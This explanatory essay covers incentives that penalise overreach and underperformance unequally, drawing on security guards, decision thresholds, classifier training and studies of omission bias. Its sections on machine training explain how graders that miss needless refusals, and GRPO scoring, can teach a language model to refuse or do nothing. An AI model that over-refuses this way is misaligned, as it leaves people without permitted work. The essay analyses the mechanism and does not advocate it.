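# How asymmetric penalties for overreach and underperformance shape agent behaviour

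## Overreach, underperformance and the penalties for each

An agent acting on someone else's behalf can fail by doing something it should not do or by not doing something it should. Whoever judges the agent rarely punishes the two failures equally, and agents, human or artificial, adapt to the difference. Suppose a shop guard sees a man take two bottles of shampoo from a shelf and walk towards the exit. The guard has not seen him at a till, so the man may be stealing, but he may also have paid at the pharmacy counter at the back. The guard has a few seconds to decide whether to stop him, and will find out only afterwards, if ever, whether he chose well.

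| | Stopping the man was warranted | Stopping the man was not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| The guard steps in | Acted rightly: the shop gets its goods back | Acted wrongly: the guard holds a paying customer at the door |
| The guard holds back | Held back wrongly: a thief leaves with the goods | Held back rightly: a customer goes home with his shopping |

In signal detection theory, an agent scores a hit when it acts and should have, and a false alarm when it acts and should not have. Holding back when it should have acted is a miss, and holding back when it should not have acted is a correct rejection.

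The guard's action is warranted only if the man is guilty, the guard has the authority to stop him, and the force he uses fits the occasion. Overreach is an action that causes unjustified harm or exceeds the agent's authority. MPR News' *Target fires security guard who turned in a shoplifter* (2014) reports the case of Dallas Northington, who saw a shoplifter twice on video and called the police. By his account, Target dismissed him because he had not filled out the proper paperwork before calling. If so, his fault was acting without authorisation, not causing harm.

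An agent underperforms when it fails to do what it should have done, whether by refusing, delaying, avoiding the case or doing too little. What a guard should have done depends on his job, which is often narrower than customers suppose. Security Magazine's *The fine line of security's role as a deterrent* divides the work into being visible, giving verbal warnings, and observing and reporting, and adds that many retailers prohibit all staff, including contractors, from engaging with a shoplifter. A guard under such a rule who watches a shoplifter leave and reports the theft has done what his employer asked.

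In economics, a principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. Many agents have more than one. A security guard, for example, answers to both the security company that pays him and the shop that hired the company, and the two may want different things. Designers of AI systems also use the term. Anthropic lists three kinds of principal for its language model Claude: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products.

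### Three sources of asymmetry

A penalty matters to an agent according to its expected value, which is its size multiplied by its likelihood. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) noted that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters, as a first approximation, as much as a certain loss of $100. Economists have treated size and likelihood as separate choices at least since *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968), which listed the chance of discovering and convicting an offender, the size of the punishment and its form as things a government can vary. An asymmetric scheme penalises overreach more heavily than underperformance, or the reverse. The asymmetry can come from the size of the penalties, the chance of detection or the choice of judge.

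The difference in size between the two penalties is the easiest to see. A Colorado supermarket fired an employee, Santino Burrola, after he followed two shoplifters out of the shop and filmed them taking $500 worth of laundry detergent, according to The New York Sun's *As Retailers Struggle With Flagrant Thievery*. The supermarket would probably not have fired a colleague who had stayed at the till.

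Even when the penalties for two mistakes are the same size, the expected penalties can differ as widely if one mistake is detected more often. A customer whom a shop guard wrongly holds has a reason to complain. When a guard lets a thief leave, nobody complains, and the shop may notice the loss only at stocktaking weeks later, with no way to connect it to a particular guard. Suppose that either mistake costs a guard a month's pay if his manager hears of it, and that the manager hears of half the wrongful stops but only one in twenty of the thieves let go. The expected penalty is then half a month's pay for a wrongful stop, ten times the twentieth of a month's pay for letting a thief go, so the scheme discourages guards from stepping in.

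Who does the judging also matters. After thieves assaulted guards who tried to stop them at a Walmart in Halifax, Nova Scotia, the local site Haligonia gathered residents' comments in *What can retail security actually do?*. One resident thought the guards had probably broken company policy and brought the trouble on themselves; another complained that guards are only there for display. Such observers also have biases, including omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful omission.

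According to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *Declination of Charges Report Into the Death of Banko Brown* (2023), Brown was leaving a Walgreens without paying when a security guard at the exit held out a hand for the goods. They fought, and the guard said that Brown threatened to stab him. He let Brown up, drew his gun and, when Brown turned back towards him, fired once. Brown died that evening; police found no knife. The guard's employer, a security contractor, had just replaced a "hands-off" policy with a "hands-on" one, according to both the report and the broadcaster KQED. The guard told detectives that he would lose his job if he failed to recover stolen items. While his employer could punish him for holding back, prosecutors had to decide whether they could prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had not acted in self-defence, and they declined to charge him. Lawyers for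 Brown's family filed a civil suit, and one of them told KQED that the guard had no reason to shoot and that directives to be more aggressive could have played a role.

The new policy more plausibly explains why the guard was wrestling over a bag of merchandise than why he fired. He said that he fired because he feared a stabbing, and that he had not drawn his gun over the goods. People he had confronted before had handed the items back.

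### Justified asymmetry and mismatch

Penalties should be proportionate to harms, so a heavier penalty for overreach is often right. The theft of two bottles of shampoo costs a shop very little, whereas a struggle at the door can leave someone injured or dead. Retailers' "no confrontation" rules exist partly for that reason and partly, The New York Sun notes, because of the retailers' own liability.

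The economics of law enforcement has an exact version of this. In the simplest model of Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a person commits a harmful act when the gain from it exceeds the expected fine. If the authorities catch offenders with probability *p*, and the act does harm *h*, the right fine is

*f* = *h* / *p*

because the expected fine, *p* times *f*, then equals the harm. An act that does $1,000 of harm and comes to light one time in four calls for a fine of $4,000. People then go ahead only where their gain is greater than the damage they do. The same reasoning underlies their argument in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the harm only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

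Their model concerns harmful acts, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful failures to act. A mismatch exists when the ratio of the expected penalties for overreach and underperformance differs from the ratio of the harms. The guard in the earlier example faces an expected penalty ten times larger for wrongly stepping in than for wrongly holding back. If a wrongful stop does ten times the harm of a theft, his incentives are about right, although nobody designed them. If the two harms are equal, he has reason to let thieves leave when he should stop them. Comparing the penalties without the harms therefore cannot show whether a mismatch exists.

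A mismatch in penalties distorts behaviour in either direction. Justia's *The Efficiency of the Tort System as a Mechanism for Deterrence* describes a firm that expects to pay two dollars in liability for every dollar of harm it causes. The firm will spend up to two dollars on precautions to prevent one dollar of damage, and some of those precautions may consist of not acting at all, as when manufacturers keep valuable medicines off the market or physicians withdraw their services. Economists call this overdeterrence. When it leads agents to systematically avoid acting where action would have been right, the result is under-action. A penalty that falls mainly on underperformance has the reverse effect, because an agent who must show results will act on weaker grounds and use rougher means. Both kinds of penalty shift the agent's threshold for acting, which is the lowest probability that action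 is warranted at which the agent does better by acting than by not acting.

A single rule can also suit some cases and not others. Expert Institute's *Security Guard Fails to Prevent Grocery Store Assault* describes a shopper whom a woman attacked with scissors while a guard stood by. An expert asked about the case said that most uniformed security companies have a "no physical contact" policy, though this guard may not have worked under one. Such a policy makes good sense when someone is stealing laundry detergent, but much less when someone is attacking a customer.

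Stigler pointed out another problem with flat penalties. If a thief will lose his hand for taking five dollars, he might as well take five thousand. Similarly, if a guard will lose his job for any physical contact, that rule gives him no further reason to be gentle once he has touched someone. Stigler also said that expected penalty is only a first approximation. Polinsky and Shavell show that people who dislike risk are easier to deter than the expected penalty suggests, so a guard with rent to pay may avoid even a small chance of dismissal.

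### Rewards and penalties in machine training

A computer program doesn't need an income, but its designers can score each of the four outcomes in the table, and training on those scores can push its behaviour in similar directions.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, or agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation and chooses an action, and a scoring rule returns a number, called a reward if it is positive and a penalty if it is negative. The agent's policy is how likely it is to take each available action in each situation. Over many attempts, training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by higher total scores become more frequent. A warehouse robot might earn 10 points for each parcel it delivers, lose 5 for each collision and score nothing for standing still. Here the collision is overreach and the undelivered parcel is underperformance. In the basic form of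 the method, a penalty influences the robot only through attempts in which it incurs one, whereas a guard can learn from a colleague's dismissal. If the scoring rule fails to register a mistake, the robot receives no penalty to learn from.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that is fluent but hard to use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a pretrained model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the name, then rambles through scraps of what looks like web text. A model that has had further training, known as post-training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Lambert groups post-training into three methods. In instruction tuning, the model imitates examples of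 good answers. In preference tuning, people compare answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The newest method rewards the model for results that a computer can verify, such as code that passes its tests. Automated graders can also take over part of the work from people. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has its model critique and revise its own responses according to written principles. All these graders play the same role as the guard's manager. If they reliably mark down harmful answers but overlook needless refusals, the model trains under an asymmetric penalty, whether or not anyone intended it.

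Many developers now use a form of reinforcement learning that scores attempts against one another, called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes its use on prompts ranging from mathematics to role-playing. Older methods train a second large model, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO dispenses with the critic. The model makes several attempts at the same task, a grader scores each one, and the average of the group serves as the standard. The advantage of attempt *i*, meaning how strongly training should encourage it, is

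*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's own reward and the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while other terms in the procedure keep the model from changing too much at once.

Because each attempt is compared with the group's average, training can encourage doing nothing as strongly as it encourages a real success. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, for one success and three failures. The average is 0.25, and the success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Now suppose the grader also subtracts a point for harm, and the four attempts earn 0, −1, −1 and −1 because the first did nothing and the other three did damage. The average is −0.75, and the attempt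 that did nothing also has an advantage of about 1.73. If all four attempts earn the same, none has an advantage, and the model learns nothing from the group about which to prefer.

*SLEA-RL* (2026) describes standard GRPO, when applied to models that carry out long tasks, as scoring each complete run against the others in its group. A run with an hour of useful work and one unauthorised deletion therefore gets a single score for both.

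### What doing nothing looks like

In most occupations, holding back still involves some activity, though the guard and the warehouse robot simply stand still. Police officers can drive their beat for a whole shift and stop nobody. An official can ask for one more document. Peacekeepers can patrol a road at the hours when they are least likely to meet an armed group, and a surgeon can send a risky patient to another hospital. A language model can refuse a request, answer that it does not know (which researchers call abstention), or stop halfway through a long task and hand the rest back. Several of these leave a respectable record, such as a logged patrol or a politely worded refusal.

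None of these is a failure in itself, because some documents really are missing, some patients should go elsewhere, and some requests should be refused. The bottom row of the table contains one right outcome and one wrong one, and they look the same from outside. A fall in police stops or a rise in refusals is therefore not enough to establish under-action without an estimate of how many of the omitted actions would have been right.

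## How the ratio of penalties sets the threshold for acting

The shop guard whose manager hears of far more wrongful stops than missed thieves faces an expected penalty for a wrongful stop that is ten times the one for letting a thief go. If he considers only his pay, he will stop someone only when he is more than 91% sure that the person is stealing. The same calculation applies to any agent who must decide whether to act without knowing which choice is right.

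### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that action is warranted, *G* the agent's gain from warranted action, *H* its penalty for unwarranted action and *M* its penalty for failing to act when action was warranted. Rightly holding back brings neither gain nor loss. An agent that acts gains *G* with probability *p* and loses *H* with probability 1 − *p*, while an agent that holds back loses *M* with probability *p*. Acting therefore pays better on average when

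*pG* − (1 − *p*)*H* > −*pM*

Adding *pM* to both sides and collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold for acting:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *G* + *M*)

The guard earns nothing extra for a rightful stop, so *G* is 0. *H* is ten times *M*, so his threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *G* + *M*, so doubling every reward and penalty doesn't change it. A bonus for acting rightly moves the threshold as far as an equal fine for failing to act, but the bonus raises the agent's income while the fine lowers it. A guard who is fined for every missed thief loses money even when holding back was the sensible choice given what he could see, so he has a reason to ask for a less busy door.

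Pattern recognition has had a version of this rule for decades. A program that sorts images or signals into classes may be allowed to "reject" a difficult one, leaving it for a person or a slower method. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for doing so, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with the model based on costs. The program answers only when the probability of its likeliest answer reaches a threshold, which depends on the relative costs of an error and a rejection. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −λ and a rejection 0, then *G* = 1, *H* = λ and *M* = 0, and the threshold is

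λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 4 gives 0.8 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Researchers now train language models with the same scoring rule.

Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the rejection rate. If the threshold rises slightly from 0.8, the program starts rejecting cases in which its answer had an 80% chance of being right. One in five of those answers would have been wrong, so the program gives up four right answers for each error it avoids. This is justified only if an error is at least four times as bad as a right answer is good.

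### A worked example

Suppose an agent has *G* = 1, *H* = 4 and *M* = 3, and these figures match the real benefits and harms. The threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. If nobody punishes omissions, *M* drops to 0 and the threshold rises to 4/5, or 0.8. If a supervisor catches one omission in ten, the expected penalty is 0.3 and the threshold is 4/5.3, or about 0.75.

Catching a tenth of the omissions thus removes only about a seventh of the excess caution. Polinsky and Shavell's rule of dividing the harm by the chance of detection would set the penalty for each caught omission at 30, which few employers could impose. An economic model of policing, discussed later, is based on differences in detection like this one.

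The more cases fall between 0.5 and 0.8, the more warranted actions the agent misses by using the higher threshold. Suppose the agent meets 200 cases, with *p* spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that 100 of them warrant action.

| Omissions punished | Threshold | Warranted actions | Unwarranted actions | Warranted cases left alone | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.50 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
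| One time in ten | 0.75 | 43 | 6 | 57 | 74% |
| Never | 0.80 | 36 | 4 | 64 | 64% |

In this example, a warranted action is worth 4, a gain of 1 plus an avoided loss of 3, and an unwarranted action loses 4. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent therefore scores 75 × 4 − 25 × 4 = 200 more than it would by never acting. With a threshold of 0.8, it scores only 128 more, a 36% smaller gain, because it doesn't act in 60 cases (30% of the total) where acting had the higher expected value. About 39 of those 60 warranted action.

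A manager who reviewed only the agent's actions would see an improvement when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.8, because the share of mistaken actions would fall from a quarter to a tenth.

When cases are evenly spread, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the right threshold, so small mismatches do much less damage than large ones. A penalty of 6 for overreach, 50% more than the harm justifies, raises the threshold to 0.6, and the agent's principal loses only 4% of the available gain. The loss would be greater if most cases had *p* just above 0.5.

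### Limits of the rule

An agent never acts if no case reaches its threshold. For instance, a guard at a door might never be more than 70% sure, from what he can see, that someone should be stopped. If *G* is 1, *H* is 4 and omissions go unpunished, he needs to be 80% sure, so he lets everyone pass. Cutting the penalty *H* from 4 to 3 lowers his threshold to 75% but doesn't change his behaviour. He won't stop anyone until the penalty falls below about 2.3, so a modest reform can fail even where penalties are the only cause of the inaction.

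Under the rule, a loss of 4 also counts exactly four times as much as a gain of 1, but a risk-averse person gives the loss more weight than that. If the person weighs the loss nine times as heavily as the gain, and nobody punishes omissions, the threshold is 0.9 instead of 0.8. Risk aversion raises the threshold whenever overreach carries the larger penalty, but it can lower the threshold when holding back does, because acting is then the cautious choice.

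Limited liability usually weakens a heavy penalty for overreach. A guard may cause an injury that costs more than he will earn in ten years, but his employer can do little more than dismiss him, and a court cannot collect money he does not have. Suppose the agent in the worked example can lose at most 2. Both penalties shrink to 2 and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the agent acts in some cases where it should hold back. If omissions go unpunished, the same cap lowers the threshold from 0.8 to about 0.67, which happens to correct part of the agent's excess caution.

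All of this assumes that the agent estimates *p* correctly. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports that this gives better results on remote-sensing images.

### Laboratory evidence on payoffs

Psychologists have tested how closely people follow the rule, mostly with simple judgements about what they see. Signal detection theory treats the evidence in each case as a number, which tends to be higher when the correct response is to act. The two kinds of case overlap, and the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, *d*′. The observer acts when the evidence exceeds a criterion, *c*, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. *Affective Bias Through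 the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the criterion that earns the most, which in the notation used here is

*c* = ln β / *d*′, where β = [P(not warranted) / P(warranted)] × [*H* / (*G* + *M*)]

This is the same rule applied to the strength of the evidence, with the base rate stated separately. When thieves are rare, the guard needs stronger evidence to be equally sure.

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) recruited 319 people online and showed them two squares for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85. Participants had to pick the square with more dots. In some trials, the screen showed that a correct answer would earn three points on one side and one point on the other, while a wrong answer earned nothing. To earn the most points, a participant should choose the one-point side only when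 at least 75% sure that it has more dots.

The participants moved their criterion in the right direction, but only roughly 30% to 40% of the way to the optimum, which corresponds to choosing the one-point side when about 60% sure it was correct. Across the trials with unequal rewards, the median optimal criterion was between 0.67 and 0.74, depending on which side was worth more and whether the announcement came before or after the dots. The median criterion participants used was between 0.19 and 0.30.

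Participants did much better when the screen said instead that one side was three times as likely to be correct. Their median criterion was then between 0.55 and 0.75, against an optimum of 0.76 to 0.95, even though the arithmetic is the same. One plausible reason is that people like to be right. Following the odds gives them the answer most likely to be correct, but following the points sometimes means choosing an answer they think is probably wrong.

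Distorted valuations may account for part of the shortfall. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, had people detect a faint target in one of two places while the rewards and probabilities varied. The same people also chose between lotteries in a separate task, which let the researchers estimate how each person weighed money and chance. Such estimates usually show that the value people place on money rises more slowly than the amount. With a typical exponent of 0.65, a reward three times as large feels about twice as large (3 to the power 0.65 is 2.04), and the threshold it justifies is 0.67 instead of 0.75.

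Even after this correction, the participants were not close to their own optimum. The best predictor of their criterion was how steeply their subjective gain rose as they moved away from the neutral point. People seem to keep shifting as long as doing so clearly increases their gain, which fits with how little they lose from a small error in the threshold.

Other experiments have given mixed results. In *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, people again shifted too little towards the better-rewarded answer, especially when they had to respond quickly, and one participant ignored the rewards altogether. But both monkeys in *Can Monkeys Choose Optimally When Faced with Noisy Stimuli and Unequal Rewards?* shifted further than the optimum.

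The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. If the agent in the worked example moved only a third of the way from 0.5 towards 0.8 on the criterion scale, it would act at about 0.61 and lose 5% of the available gain instead of 36%. The 5% figure is probably too optimistic for a guard. Zheng and colleagues' participants played for a small bonus, received no feedback after each answer and lost nothing by being wrong, whereas a guard can lose his job and hears when colleagues lose theirs.

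### Penalties and what a classifier learns

So far the probability *p* has been a given. In practice an agent has to estimate it, for example by watching a customer or studying an X-ray, and the penalties may affect how well it does so. Economists call information endogenous when the amount an agent acquires depends on its incentives.

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studies this in machine classifiers, programs that assign images to categories. Its main example is detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. A false alarm inconveniences the patient, but a miss may be fatal. If a miss is 99 times as bad (*H* = 1, *M* = 99, *G* = 0), the threshold is 0.01, so the program should flag any X-ray with at least a 1% chance of showing pneumonia. The heavier penalty here is for underperformance, but the mathematics is the same if it is for overreach.

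An engineer can build the 99-to-1 ratio into the program at either of two stages. Classifiers learn by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the program gives a low probability to the correct category. In weighted training, the engineer multiplies the loss on every pneumonia image by 99. Alternatively, the engineer trains the program neutrally, so that it learns to output honest probabilities, and applies the ratio afterwards. With two categories, an honest probability *q* then becomes

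99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*)

Weighted training is common. It relies on the assumption, which Autor and colleagues call the aligned learning premise, that a program meets its user's standards better if it trains on those standards.

Autor and colleagues proved that if *q* is the true probability, the adjusted output is what a program should produce under the weighted loss. Two programs that had learned equally well would therefore score the same with either method, so any difference in their scores must come from what they learned.

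They compared the two routes in two applications, training each program five times. In the first, a deep neural network diagnosed chest X-rays, with the extra weight on one of four conditions at a time. In the second, a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, sorted everyday images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the extra weight on the hardest category in each. They scored every program on images it had not trained on, using the weighted loss and a utility measure that credits correct classifications and counts the emphasised category 99 times as much.

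| Emphasised category | Loss: weighted training | Loss: neutral, then adjusted | Utility: weighted training | Utility: neutral, then adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
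| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Neutral training gave a lower average loss in every row, even though the weighted programs were trained to reduce that loss. The reduction was about 7% for pneumonia, 27% for cats and 15% for maple trees. In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five neutral runs beat the best of the five weighted ones. The gains in utility were smaller, and there were none for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) or infiltration. This is unsurprising, since a better probability changes the final classification only if it crosses the threshold.

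Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks that a single loss governs: learning how likely each category is, and choosing an output given that likelihood. The 99-to-1 weights suit the second task but weaken the pressure to learn the first. If one X-ray has a 10% chance of showing pneumonia and another has a 50% chance, a neutrally trained program should output 10% and 50%. Under the weights, the best outputs are about 92% and 99%, so telling the two X-rays apart reduces the loss only slightly. Training makes small adjustments in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest, so it does little to teach the program the difference. If all the weight fell on pneumonia, the program could reach a perfect score by reporting pneumonia every time, without using the image.

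Multiplying all the weights by a constant would not help, because engineers would then have to make each adjustment smaller to keep the training stable. The flattening is also uneven, and at very low or very high probabilities the weighted loss can be steeper than the neutral one. Autor and colleagues therefore acknowledge that weighted training might do better where the early stages of learning are easy.

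The program's outputs need to reflect the ratio of harms, but the engineer does better to apply that ratio after training than during it. Statisticians have a simpler possible explanation for this, which is that an unweighted estimate is generally more precise than a weighted one when all observations are equally noisy. But if that were the reason, the neutral program should win even without the adjustment, and weighted training clearly beat the neutral program's raw outputs.

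In 2001 the computer scientist Charles Elkan conjectured that it might make little difference whether costs are built into training or applied at the decision, and results from studies with only two categories have broadly supported this. Autor and colleagues found their clear losses with many categories and an extreme ratio, in programs that classify one image at a time. They did not test agents that act over many steps, where a penalty also affects which situations the agent learns from.

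Training neutrally also has a practical advantage. If the hospital later decides that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it can keep the same program and move the threshold from 0.01 to about 0.05. A program trained on the old ratio may never have learned the distinctions that the new ratio requires. Similarly, a guard who has worked for years under a rule against stepping in has had little reason to learn to tell a thief from a customer who has already paid, so he may still be unable to do so after the rule changes.

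## Why people punish harmful acts more than harmful omissions

Few managers work out how severely they should penalise a shop guard for a wrongful stop and for a missed thief. Most agents face penalties that come from the ordinary reactions of customers, jurors, voters and colleagues, who tend to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act.

### Vaccines, salad dressing and omission bias

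Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely, but its side effects kill some children, not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students named the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should still make vaccination compulsory. Any rate below 10 per 10,000 saves lives on balance, so someone who cared only about the number of deaths would accept 9 per 10,000. Only 9% of the students did. Another 57% gave a figure between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no deaths from the vaccine.

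When the same students had to suppose that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, the share accepting the maximum rose to 47%, although the death rates were the same as before. A fivefold increase in the vaccine's price made almost no difference, so the students were not simply saving money.

In another of the experiments, students deciding for an imaginary child of their own would tolerate an average of about 5.5 deaths in 10,000 from the vaccine. The figure fell to about 4.4 when they learned that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine and that no test could identify them, even though the overall risk had not changed. Learning of a similar group vulnerable to the flu had no effect. Missing information about who is at risk seems to deter people from acting but not from holding back. Several students explained their choice in terms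 of responsibility, and one wrote, "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine."

American liability law in the 1980s also treated harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. According to Ritov and Baron, the Sabin polio vaccine was safer overall than the Salk vaccine but occasionally caused polio, whereas the Salk vaccine sometimes failed to prevent it. Courts held the Sabin vaccine's producer liable for the cases it caused, but nobody sued the Salk vaccine's producer over the cases it failed to prevent.

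Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, studied how people judge someone who means to do harm. In one story, John, a club tennis player, is at dinner with the professional Ivan Lendl the night before they meet in a final. John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, which Ivan is allergic to. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Of 57 students, 37 (65%) rated the silence as less immoral than the recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, a witness to a car accident protects a neighbour either by lying to the police or by keeping quiet, and 39 students (68%) judged the silence less harshly. Among students who made a distinction, the average gap was about 28 points on a 100-point scale.

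To test whether the students had assumed that John wanted the harm more when he spoke up, Spranca and colleagues wrote a version in which he is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 36 new participants, 33 said that John's intention was the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 still judged the recommendation worse, and none judged the silence worse. A smaller share of people showed the bias this time, though the researchers had also changed how they asked the question.

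The bias was weaker still when people chose between medical options. Participants rated treating and not treating an infection when one option carried a 20% risk of brain damage and the other 15%. They preferred doing nothing in 13% of comparisons where treatment was safer, and preferred treatment in 2% of those where doing nothing was safer. Ritov and Baron likewise describe people who show the bias as a substantial minority, which fits this result but is hard to reconcile with their own result on compulsory vaccination.

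Critics have questioned how general the effect is. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb challenged the vaccination research, partly because participants had to balance probabilities instead of simply choosing whether to vaccinate. Others suspected that the bias appears only when people see both versions of a story side by side. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) tested this by repeating the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans online, each of whom read only one version of each story. The harmful act was still rated more immoral, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the active version would judge John more harshly than one of the silent version about 62% of the time.

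These readers also rated the acts as more intentional, by 0.28 and 0.58 standard deviations. Outside the laboratory, people usually see only one version of events and have to guess the motives, so some of what looks like bias may be a reasonable inference about intent.

In Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias*, acts that led to the worse of two outcomes always seemed worse than omissions with the same result. This difference shrank or reversed when the result was the better outcome. An agent may therefore get extra credit for a successful act, which partly offsets the extra blame for a harmful one.

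### A game in which punishing omissions was cheaper

Punishing someone, unlike judging a story, usually requires giving something up. *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 580 people in which real money was at stake. In the main one, 210 people played in groups of five, with new roles each round. One player could press a red button to gain 40 points by making a victim lose 120. Two others could then press green buttons to restore the victim's loss, at a cost of 40 points, which they shared if both pressed. If the first player pressed red and nobody pressed green, a bystander could propose fines of up to 30 points each for the red presser and the two players who had not helped. The fines took effect if the victim agreed, and every three points of fines cost the bystander and victim one point between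 them.

In a second version, the harm occurred only if two players pressed red, and one player could undo it by pressing green. Fining that player for not pressing green costs half as much as fining both players who pressed red, and a player who expects the fine has the same reason to protect the victim. If people punished acts only because it is usually cheaper, they should have switched to punishing omissions here. The table shows the bystanders' proposals in rounds where the harm occurred.

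| Version | Fine actors only | Fine omitters only | Fine both | Fine nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One actor, two omitters | 15% | 5% | 35% | 45% |
| Two actors, one omitter | 11% | 5% | 36% | 48% |

Even with two actors and one omitter, 32 of 37 groups still proposed heavier average fines for acts. But of the 110 bystanders who proposed any fine when they could punish both acts and omissions, 86 (78%) fined an omitter at least once. Cost also had some influence. Bystanders spent about 1.1 points more on punishing an act than on punishing an omission, and about half a point less on punishing someone who shared responsibility with another player.

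A follow-up with two actors and two omitters removed the difference in cost. All 23 groups still proposed heavier fines for acts, averaging 4.2 points for acts and 1.2 for omissions.

### Evidence, numbers and norms

Peter DeScioli and colleagues propose that people punish harmful omissions less because omissions are harder to prove. Handfield and colleagues illustrate this with an air traffic controller. If she tells a pilot that no collision is coming when one is, the cockpit recorder captures her words. If she says nothing, nobody can easily tell whether she meant harm or had fainted. In experiments by DeScioli and colleagues, people condemned omissions more when they left a physical trace, even when the intentions were equally bad. The researchers also found that people who want to do harm for their own benefit prefer to do it by omission, which makes sense if omissions are harder to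 prove.

Another explanation is that many people are usually responsible for the same omission. One person drops litter on a beach, but everyone who walks past could have picked it up. A rule against dropping litter therefore needs fewer punishments than a rule requiring people to collect it.

A third explanation is that societies have more rules against acts than rules requiring them. Norms can also affect what people regard as a cause. If some plants die because nobody watered them, people blame the neighbour who promised to do it, although everyone else also failed to water them.

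Handfield and colleagues' game removed the difference in evidence, since players could see every refusal, and reversed the difference in numbers. Players still punished acts more heavily. The explanation from norms fits this result better, as 51% of players thought it fairer to punish acts, 30% thought both equally fair and 19% thought it fairer to punish omissions. In the statistical model, a bystander who most strongly favoured punishing acts would spend 2.6 points more on punishing an act than an omission, compared with 0.6 points more for one who thought both equally fair. But players gave these opinions after the game, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. The explanations are also compatible. Differences in evidence and numbers could explain why rules against acts became common, and people may then apply those rules out of habit where neither difference exists.

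If norms determine which omissions people punish, people should be less lenient toward someone whose job is to act. A guard with orders to intervene, for example, breaks a rule by ignoring a thief, while a shopper does not. Ritov and Baron report that omission bias can reverse when the decision-maker holds a position of responsibility.

### Blame for touching a problem

Jai Dhyani's essay *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* describes, and rejects, a common attitude that anyone who notices or interacts with a problem becomes to blame for it, even if they make it slightly better. In 2010, New York chose at random which homeless applicants would enter an assistance programme and tracked the rest for comparison. The programme was already helping as many people as it could, yet a borough president accused the city of using vulnerable people as guinea pigs. Two years later, a marketing firm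 paid 13 homeless volunteers in Austin to offer wireless internet to festival visitors. The press harshly criticised the firm but not the many others that did nothing for homeless people.

The examples are anecdotes that Dhyani chose to support the point, and critics may have had other reasons to object. For example, one reader replied that a firm that profits from homeless workers gains an interest in there being homeless people. Where the attitude does exist, it gives agents a reason to avoid looking for problems. The penalty for underperformance then falls mainly on people who tried, because an inspector who visits a factory and misses a fault may lose her job, while one who never visits may escape notice.

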